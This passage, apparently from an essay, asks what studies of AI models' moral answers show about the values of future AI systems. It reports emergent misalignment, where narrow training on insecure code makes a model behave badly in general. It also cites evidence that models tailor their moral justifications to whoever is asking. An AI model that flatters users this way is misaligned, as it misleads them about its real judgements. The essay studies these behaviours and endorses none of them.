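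In his exchange with Shah, Barnett mentions this pressure, saying that companies seem to be pushing AI systems to be "inhumanly altruistic and kind". He takes this as evidence that the systems won't be alien underneath. Shah replies that "inhumanly" is a good example of what he would call different. The models' altruism in the drought-like dilemmas supports Barnett's prediction about how they would behave, but it doesn't show why they behave that way. They may care about people, or they may only be responding to pressure from the companies.

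If deliberate training can instil altruism, other training can presumably remove it. Sometimes this happens by accident. In what AI researchers call emergent misalignment, a finished model is trained on some narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, and starts behaving badly in conversations that have nothing to do with code. One possible explanation is that the model has learned from human writing which traits go together. If it learns to act like a careless or malicious programmer, it may take on the rest of that person's character.

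This would make a model's values less likely to persist, since a small change made for an unrelated reason could alter how it treats everyone. Human values are rarely so easy to upset. Someone who starts cutting corners at work doesn't usually stop caring about her children. But the same linkage could help a utilitarian, if training a model to be kind in a few situations made it kind in many others. It would also make it hard to teach a model fine distinctions, such as exactly how to weigh pleasure against pain.

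*Utility Engineering* argues that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough as models become more autonomous, and proposes changing the underlying utilities directly. Values instilled this way might last longer than changes to outward behaviour alone. But someone would have to decide what the utilities should be, and an error in that decision would affect every copy of the model.

Models may also change human values. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maier warns people not to rely uncritically on what models tell them. If hundreds of millions of people take their dilemmas to the same few models, a slight bias towards inaction could move them all in the same direction, and most of them would regard the result as their own considered opinion.

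### How much this says about future AI systems

The last section used *r* for the fraction of their values that AI systems copy from humans, and *q* for the weight that a value would get if they acquired it some other way. Models' answers are almost entirely evidence about *r*, because the models learned from text by people who care about one another, and developers then trained them to sound caring. When such a model recommends altruism, we learn that copying works fairly well, but not whether a mind that started from something other than human text would come to care about anyone's experience.

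The six models that Keshmirian and colleagues tested are also not independent observations, because they came from four companies that trained them on much the same kind of text using similar methods. To learn about *q*, researchers would need something like a model trained on text in which nobody ever minded anyone else's pain, and they would have trouble finding enough such text.

Copying can also be shallow. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites evidence that models' judgements about particular cases don't match the abstract principles they endorse, and that models adapt their moral justifications to whoever seems to be asking. A model might therefore give utilitarian reasons to a utilitarian and Kantian reasons to a Kantian, leaving both thinking it agrees with them. People do this too, but most also have views they will defend even when they could suffer for it,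 whereas a model risks nothing when it answers a questionnaire.

What a model says about a dilemma may also differ from what it does during a task. Most of these studies recorded only what models said, usually about imaginary people. An AI system that manages a company's supply of chickens makes thousands of decisions that affect animals without anyone asking it a moral question. If it always buys from the cheapest farm, its stated concern for animals makes no difference to them. Psychologists have the same problem with people who promise to donate an imaginary bonus, but they can check tax records to see who gives.

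The dilemmas in these studies also leave out much the same questions as the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, including whether to create more happy people and which digital minds can feel. A model could answer every dilemma as a perfect utilitarian would and still have no view on either question, so a high score is compatible with almost any *t*.

No model has yet reflected freely for long. Six rounds of discussion under instructions to agree are a short and constrained test, while a successor might have a thousand years to think. Researchers could run a better test with existing models by giving many copies different moral starting points, telling them to look for the best objections instead of a consensus, and seeing whether their views converged over several months. If copies from every starting point ended up caring about experience, the explanation might still be the human text they all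 learned from. If they ended up with different values, it would be harder to believe that reflection alone leads anyone to these values.
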